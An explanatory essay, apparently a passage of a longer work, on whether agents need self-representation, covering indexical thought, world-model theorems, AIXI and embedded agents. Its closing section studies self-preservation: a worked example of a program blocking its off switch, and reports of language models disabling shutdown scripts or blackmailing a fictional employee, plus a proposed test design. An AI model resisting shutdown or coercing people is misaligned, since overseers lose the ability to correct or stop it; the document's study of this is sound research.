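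*Acting Without Me* (2020) points out that a single action that can be explained without first-person thought is enough to refute the claim that all action requires it. Cappelen and Dever imagine a god who puts a beer on a table just by intending it to be there. If such a god is possible, not every possible agent needs a thought about itself, but this tells us little about how people act. Cappelen and Dever suspect that much human action is also impersonal, such as correcting a car's course when it skids, though they admit that this is an armchair suspicion.

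### Getting from the plan to the person

Their critics argue that carrying out the plan still requires a first-person element. José Luis Bermúdez, whose argument Cappelen and Dever set out, starts from the premise that a set of beliefs and desires cannot fully explain an action if someone could have them all and not act. François could have all the impersonal beliefs and desires but not duck, because he believed he was not François. The impersonal explanation must therefore be incomplete. Bermúdez also asks why people would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to them that they might have won.

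Cappelen and Dever reply that this argument does not apply to Herman, because his beliefs don't refer to him and so he can't be mistaken about who he is. They also reject the first premise. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but we don't conclude that an explanation of why she picked it up must include a belief about torture. Explanations of action assume normal conditions, and people normally know who they are.

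That is a good reply for people, but it depends on how often an agent is unsure of its identity. If such doubt were as common as thirst, an explanation that left it out would often predict the wrong action.

Stephan Torre and Dilip Ninan illustrate the problem with two people. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, François and Anais both believe that François is in danger, and both want him to be safe. François ducks and Anais runs for help. The actions available to each of them seem to explain the difference, since Anais cannot move François's body.

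Torre therefore describes a case in which two people are equally able to act. David's trousers are on fire, and Susan sees it. Without her knowledge, a wireless link connects her neurons to the part of David's brain that controls movement, so she could make him stop, drop and roll. She wants this to happen as much as he does, yet only David does it. The natural explanation is that Susan doesn't know she can. Cappelen and Dever deny that an agent needs such knowledge, because an exhausted runner can finish a race while believing she can't. They suggest that David is in the habit of using his own muscles, whereas Susan has never practised using them. They concede that this is only a sketch of an answer.

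Cappelen and Dever take the variety of their critics' replies as a sign that there was never a good argument for the essential indexical, but the replies would also vary if Cappelen and Dever's own view had several faults. Most philosophers do not seem to have changed their minds. Morgan (2023) quotes the claim that active engagement with the world presupposes indexical thought, and treats it as a more standard view than scepticism. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, in the sense he meant in 1979. That sense may be narrower than many readers assumed, since Anderson and Perlis quote an earlier clarification in which Perry says that indexicals seemed essential to *expressing* certain thoughts, not to having them.

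### One controller and three carts

The disagreement between the two sides is easier to see in a simple machine. A greenhouse has three watering carts on parallel tracks. Cart 1 is 2 metres from the door, cart 2 is at 5 metres and cart 3 is at 9 metres. A dry row of plants crosses all the tracks at 6 metres. A computer, the controller, can send the commands "forwards" (away from the door), "back" and "water".

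At first a cable connects the controller only to cart 2. With a camera on the cart, the controller only has to represent that the dry row is 1 metre ahead. With a camera on the ceiling, it has to represent the positions of both the row and cart 2. It doesn't need to represent that cart 2 is its own in either case, because its commands can't go anywhere else.

An engineer then replaces the cable with a switch that staff can set to any of the three carts. With the ceiling camera, the controller now has a problem, because "forwards" is right for carts 1 and 2 but wrong for cart 3. If all three settings are equally likely and it doesn't know which one is in use, its best first move is "forwards", which will be wrong a third of the time. The information it lacks about which way to go is

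−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

This figure was zero with the single cable. But if the switch changes the camera along with the cart, the problem disappears, because the picture and the commands always belong to the same cart. The rule "the row is ahead, go forwards" then works on all three.

| | Camera on the connected cart | Camera on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wired to cart 2 | Where the row is relative to the camera | Positions of the row and cart 2 |
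| Switched among three carts | Where the row is relative to the camera | Positions of the row and all three carts, and which cart is connected |

Variation alone therefore doesn't create a need for self-representation. The controller has to represent which body it controls only if it can get information about the carts from somewhere other than the cart it is moving. Perry's shopper was in this position because the trail on the floor could have come from anyone's cart, whereas looking into his own cart would have given him information only about that cart.

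Cappelen and Dever could accept every entry in the table. They describe a similar machine, Robbie the Robot, which marks its own position on a map with the label "R" and treats R as one object among many. Its programs use R to guide its movements, so Robbie can put a book on a table without a further belief that R is Robbie itself. On their view, "the switch is set to cart 3" is also an impersonal fact about a switch.

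A defender of first-person thought could answer that R is special because Robbie's programs use it to steer Robbie's own limbs. Anderson and Perlis suggest that this connection matters more than the word "I". In their example, a robot's repair routine might be able to drive the robot itself to the workshop only if the fault is stored under its internal name, JP-B4. If the robot instead stored "I am leaking oil", it would look for a robot called "I" to tow away, then report that it couldn't find one.

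Cappelen and Dever object that if a first-person belief is just whatever belief suffices to produce action, then action requires one by definition. Anderson and Perlis's test avoids this objection. The controller with a camera on its cart waters the plants without a symbol for the cart, so even by that test it acts without representing itself.

The disagreement is harder to settle if the greenhouse has two identical controllers, A and B, each with its own switch. A display shows that A is connected to cart 1 and B to cart 3. Like Lewis's gods, a controller could have all the information on the display and still be unable to tell which line applied to it. An engineer could fix this by letting each controller read only its own line. Otherwise, the controller could send a brief command and detect which cart moved, much as people found their own figure in the self-orienting games.

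If the controller learns from this test that it is A, there are good reasons to call what it has learned a belief. The controller has to acquire this information from evidence, might get it wrong, and has to revise it when things change. It also uses the information to apply public facts to its own actions, which is the role Perry gave to "I". Cappelen and Dever could instead call the result a new link between plans and motors, as they do with David's habit of using his own muscles, but a habit formed while controlling cart 1 would send cart 3 the wrong way after somebody moved the switch. Their description is better for the single cable, where the controller had nothing to learn or get wrong.

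A controller can also have the opposite problem. Salje (2019), in *The Essential Non-Indexical*, adds a third god, who cannot identify himself with anything he thinks of by name or description, and asks what advantage human agents have over him. One advantage may be that they can act on messages that refer to them by name. The controller that sees only through its cart's camera can water the plants on any of the three carts, but if someone sends the message "cart 3, stop", it cannot tell whether to obey.

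## Must an artificial agent model itself to pursue goals?

The greenhouse controllers had only one job, watering a row of plants. An agent that can reach many different goals might need a model of the world, and that model might have to include the agent itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the first of these ideas. It shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, a researcher can work out how its environment behaves just by giving it goals and recording its choices.

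### What a capable agent must know

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions available, and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such lists. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list.

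For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90% of the best.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. The researcher has the robot flash a green or red light and then push the door ten times. The robot meets its goal if it flashes green and the door opens at most r times, or if it flashes red and the door opens more than r times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should choose the light that matches the more likely result.

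If r is 6, the door opens at most r times with probability 0.35, so a perfect robot flashes red. If r is 7, the probability is 0.62, and the robot flashes green. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/10. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, but with 100 pushes, a switch at 70 narrows the range to 0.694–0.704. The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and outcome until the model is complete.

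An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues proved that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two subgoals, the push and its result, and the flash adds one more. A goal with 100 pushes therefore has depth 201. With δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.05. For a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.14, and nine times as many pushes would bring that limit back to about 0.05. So even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

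An agent whose goals all concern the next step is an exception, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

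The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. Information about the door's probability might be spread across the robot's habits, so the theorem guarantees only an implicit world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The second extension is weaker than it sounds because the agent in the proof makes one informed choice at the start, then moves at random until the required events have happened, however long that takes. It may reach its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

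The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that they summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, however, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which could mean doing the same thing in every state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that control requires a model in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

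*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version of the good regulator theorem. If a system can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. Even a doorstop can be interpreted this way, as having a single unchanging "belief" that the door is somewhere acceptable. The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its temperature steady, but the beliefs attributed to them are still about the environment, so the theorem doesn't show that self-regulation implies a self-model.

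### Is the agent in its own model?

A robot's body can be part of the environment's state. If the state includes the battery level, a robot that can reach goals that take many steps must encode how quickly driving drains the battery, just as it encodes how often the door sticks. In this sense the theorem implies some self-knowledge. But the recovered model doesn't distinguish the robot's own battery from any other object, and it predicts what would follow each action but not which action the robot will take. The theorem also can't explain how the robot tells its own actions from other events, because it assumes that distinction.

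Designers often leave an agent's body out of its model because the body doesn't vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) assumes a single fixed body and notes that an agent with several possible bodies would need an extra variable for the current one. The greenhouse controller with the ceiling camera needed such a variable once a switch replaced its cable.

The theorem also doesn't cover situations where an agent could be destroyed, which are the ones where survival would give it the strongest reason to model itself. The theorem applies only if the agent can find a way back from every state, and a robot that has fallen down a stairwell and broken its processor can't.

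### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, shows what can go wrong when an agent is missing from its own model. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment, that environment starts with a weight of

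2^(−K)

so a program that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and then plans the actions with the highest expected reward.

No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, so AIXI is not among the programs it considers, and its model of the world never includes its own way of choosing. Critics illustrate the problem with a machine that approximates AIXI and can earn a reward of 1 in each of the next ten steps. It could instead earn 5 in the first step by dropping an anvil on a jammed lever, but the lever is on top of its own hardware. If its model predicts that rewards will continue as usual, it calculates a total of 5 + 9 = 14 for dropping the anvil and 10 for leaving it alone. It therefore drops the anvil, which destroys its hardware and leaves it with a total of only 5.

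AIXI can partly represent this danger. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so it can represent its rewards ending. It might also learn that its view goes dark when something hits its camera, and infer that a blow to the computer would be worse. But it can't learn about its complete destruction from experience, and it can't represent why the danger exists, which is that the computer makes its choices. If an engineer replaced its program with one that chose at random, AIXI could represent this only as a world in which its choices no longer had any effect.

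AIXI has a similar problem with other agents like itself. It considers only computable environments, and a world that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict such a world.

### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers have proposed several repairs. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues widened AIXI's list of possible worlds to include ones that contain other agents of the same kind, though each agent still treated its own choices as coming from outside. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which has an explicit self-model because it predicts its own future actions as well as the environment. But it learns about itself only from its actions and about the environment only from its observations, so it doesn't use what it learns about one to improve its model of the other.

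In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combined the two models. Their *embedded* agents consider possible universes, each containing the agent and everything around it. An agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in when it acts, and again when it observes the result. The agent can therefore learn something about the rest of the world from its own action.

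The ideal version of this agent works out its best future actions directly, so it doesn't need to predict them. More practical versions plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-model to estimate what they will do after that. As the self-model learns from these improved choices, the agent comes to expect that it will improve in the future.

The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its list of universes includes the real one. This is hard to arrange when two agents model each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list may change what the second agent does, which would require a new entry in the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues proved that an idealized predictor, which could not be built in practice, avoids this problem because it can handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

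An embedded agent could in principle represent an anvil crushing its own hardware the same way it represents an anvil crushing any other machine. But it may not recognise the danger in time, because its predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only in the long run, and dropping the anvil on itself would destroy it before then.

### Playing against a twin

Embedded agents differ most clearly from ordinary ones in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what one agent receives.

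| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q, whatever this agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2q on average, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 for any q. If the other agent is an exact copy, it defects for the same reason, and each receives 1, although each would have received 2 if both had cooperated.

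An embedded agent can consider the possibility that both agents are running the same program. Suppose it gives this a probability of α, and otherwise expects the other to cooperate with probability q regardless. If they are copies, they will make the same choice, so

value of cooperating = 2α + 2(1 − α)q

value of defecting = α + (1 − α)(1 + 2q) = 1 + 2(1 − α)q

Cooperating is better by 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy.

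It can also discover this by playing. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Say that α starts at 0.3, and that a policy picked at random from those the agent considers would defect in the first round with probability 1/2 and in both of the first two with probability 1/4. Both agents defect in the first round. Matching choices are more likely between copies, so α rises to

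0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/2) ≈ 0.46

They defect again, and α rises to 0.63. Both cooperate from the third round on. If α starts too low, they may defect forever.

Predicting its own actions is not enough to make an agent cooperate. Self-AIXI does this but would still defect, because it doesn't treat its actions as evidence about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues proved that even an embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one if its initial beliefs about itself are independent of those about the rest of the world.

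The result also depends on a disputed decision rule. The agent calculates P(twin cooperates | I cooperate), which treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. A causal decision theorist would instead use P(twin cooperates | do(I cooperate)). Neither agent's choice affects the other's, so under the causal rule defecting is better by 1 even against a known copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the conditional rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models learn such conditional probabilities.

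The sequence models that had to find a prize were misled when they treated their own choices as evidence of where it was, because their choices didn't depend on its location. The twins' choices, however, come from the same program, so each twin can soundly infer the other's choice from its own. The dispute is over whether that inference should guide the choice.

### Bennett's comparison

Bennett (2026) compares this framework with Stack Theory and thinks the two programmes arrived at similar ideas independently. In both, an agent has to model itself as part of the world and needs nested models to predict other agents. Bennett credits Meulemans and colleagues with a single Bayesian account of how agents that are still learning can predict one another consistently.

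But Bennett argues that an agent could predict itself well and still fail in three ways. It might not distinguish what it caused from what it only observed, know how an audience will interpret its reports, or be able to bind itself to a promise. A robot that has to find its own body on camera could fail in the first way. The embedded agents don't have this problem because their history is already divided into actions and observations, whereas Bennett's learner has to work out which events were its own interventions.

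Bennett would also replace the preference for short programs with his preference for weak hypotheses, which might reduce cooperation. A universe with two copies of one agent can be described in about half the length needed for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so favouring short descriptions makes α larger. But "the other agent is exactly like me" is a very specific hypothesis, so a preference for weak hypotheses might count against it. It is unclear whether agents that followed Bennett's rule would still cooperate with their twins.

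### Three jobs for a self-model

An artificial agent could use a self-model to protect the machine it runs on, to predict others who are predicting it, or to judge its own limits. An implicit model may be enough for some versions of each task.

A cleaning robot can learn to avoid stairs without storing any fact about how fragile it is, if its training penalises every fall. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) gives an example of control with little self-representation. A small neural network compensated perfectly for its own actions when it predicted what it would sense, but when researchers tried to read from its internal state whether it had acted recently, they detected this in only 12.3% of cases, close to chance. The paper concludes that a system also needs a dedicated channel through which information about its actions can enter its state.

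Habits fail when a danger is new and the agent learns of it through a description. If an agent reads a notice that server 14 will be switched off at noon, it can protect its work only if it has some record that the work depends on that server. It has to combine that record with the notice, which is much easier if the record is explicit.

An agent can sometimes predict others without a self-model. If an opponent repeats the agent's last move, the agent can learn that defecting now leads to defection next time, just as it learns the effects of any other action. It needs to know more when the opponent predicts its choice before it acts, because the prediction depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that has met copies of itself many times might learn to cooperate with them out of habit. To cooperate with a copy at their first meeting, it needs some way to represent that the other program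 is the same as its own, even if it only compares two files.

A world model can also implicitly contain knowledge of the agent's own limits. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. Suppose the repair has five steps and the robot completes each with probability 0.9. Its chance of success is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so it should look for an engineer if its chance of finding one is 0.7. If it completed each step with probability 0.95, its chance of success would be 0.77 and it should attempt the repair. In the theorem, these probabilities are facts about the environment, so a robot that is good at enough such choices must encode how skilled it is at the repair steps.

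The recovered world model need not encode how well the agent thinks. The theorem compares each agent with the best possible one, which never loses its place in a long procedure. The steadier robot may often lose its place. If so, it should find the engineer after all. To work this out, it needs information about how it is likely to choose, and the recovered world model does not include this.

Upreti and colleagues define an agent's world model to include its own capabilities and limits, but only if the agent can use that information to choose, check or revise its actions. Language models partly meet this condition, since their stated confidence tends to be higher when they are right, but they often fail to act on it. Upreti and colleagues suggest adding a separate monitor that follows the agent's progress and can intervene. A simpler agent could learn a habit of handing difficult jobs to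 an engineer, but an agent with an explicit estimate of its own reliability could also adjust when it heard that the engineer was on holiday.

### Does self-preservation need a self?

An agent might protect itself without valuing its own existence or even representing itself, because most goals are harder to reach after being switched off. Suppose a program that arranges deliveries runs on a certain computer. A parcel will arrive with probability 0.95 if the computer stays on and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 40% chance that somebody will switch it off. The program could prevent this, but the effort would lower the parcel's chances to 0.90. Then

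P(parcel arrives | leave the switch alone) = 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57

P(parcel arrives | block the switch) = 0.90

A program whose only goal is to deliver the parcel will block the computer's off switch if its world model includes the computer's effect on the delivery. It doesn't need to represent the computer as the one it runs on, because the calculation would be the same if the switch controlled a delivery van. Cappelen and Dever could add this case to their examples of impersonal action.

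The program has no reason to block the switch if a backup computer would deliver the parcel just as reliably, if its goal concerns only the next step, or if its goal includes allowing people to switch it off. An agent whose goals included its own continued existence would have a reason to resist even with a backup ready. It would also have to represent which computer, or which running program, was itself.

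In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether language models would resist being shut down. In a typical experiment, a model doing a series of small tasks learned that its computer would shut down before it finished. Many models allowed the shutdown, but others disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in some runs, occasionally after being explicitly told to allow it. In role-played office scenarios, some models blackmailed a fictional employee who planned to replace them.

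These models may have been protecting their ability to finish the task, as the delivery program did. Or they may have been given conflicting instructions without a clear order of priority. In some experiments, resistance fell sharply or disappeared when researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority. Training may also have rewarded the models for getting around obstacles, and they may have treated the shutdown script as another obstacle. Or they may have been role-playing, since their training data includes plenty of fiction about machines that refuse to die. Some models resisted more when told they would never run again. That seems to favour a concern with survival, but a more dramatic warning might also encourage more dramatic role play.

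None of these experiments required the model to represent itself. The model could disable the script knowing only that the script would stop the work. A better experiment would separate the model's own computer from the computer needed for the task, and give clear instructions throughout.

| What is about to shut down | If resistance serves the task | If resistance serves the agent's survival |
|---|---|---|
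| Its own computer, with the task unfinished | Resists | Resists |
| Another computer that the task needs | Resists | Allows it |
| Its own computer, with a backup ready to finish the task | Allows it | Resists |

Most published tests resemble the first row, where the two explanations make the same prediction. An agent with both motives would resist in all three cases, so the last row is the most informative about survival. Researchers would still have to rule out role play, perhaps by identifying the computer only by an unfamiliar serial number, which the agent would have to recognise as that of its own computer.
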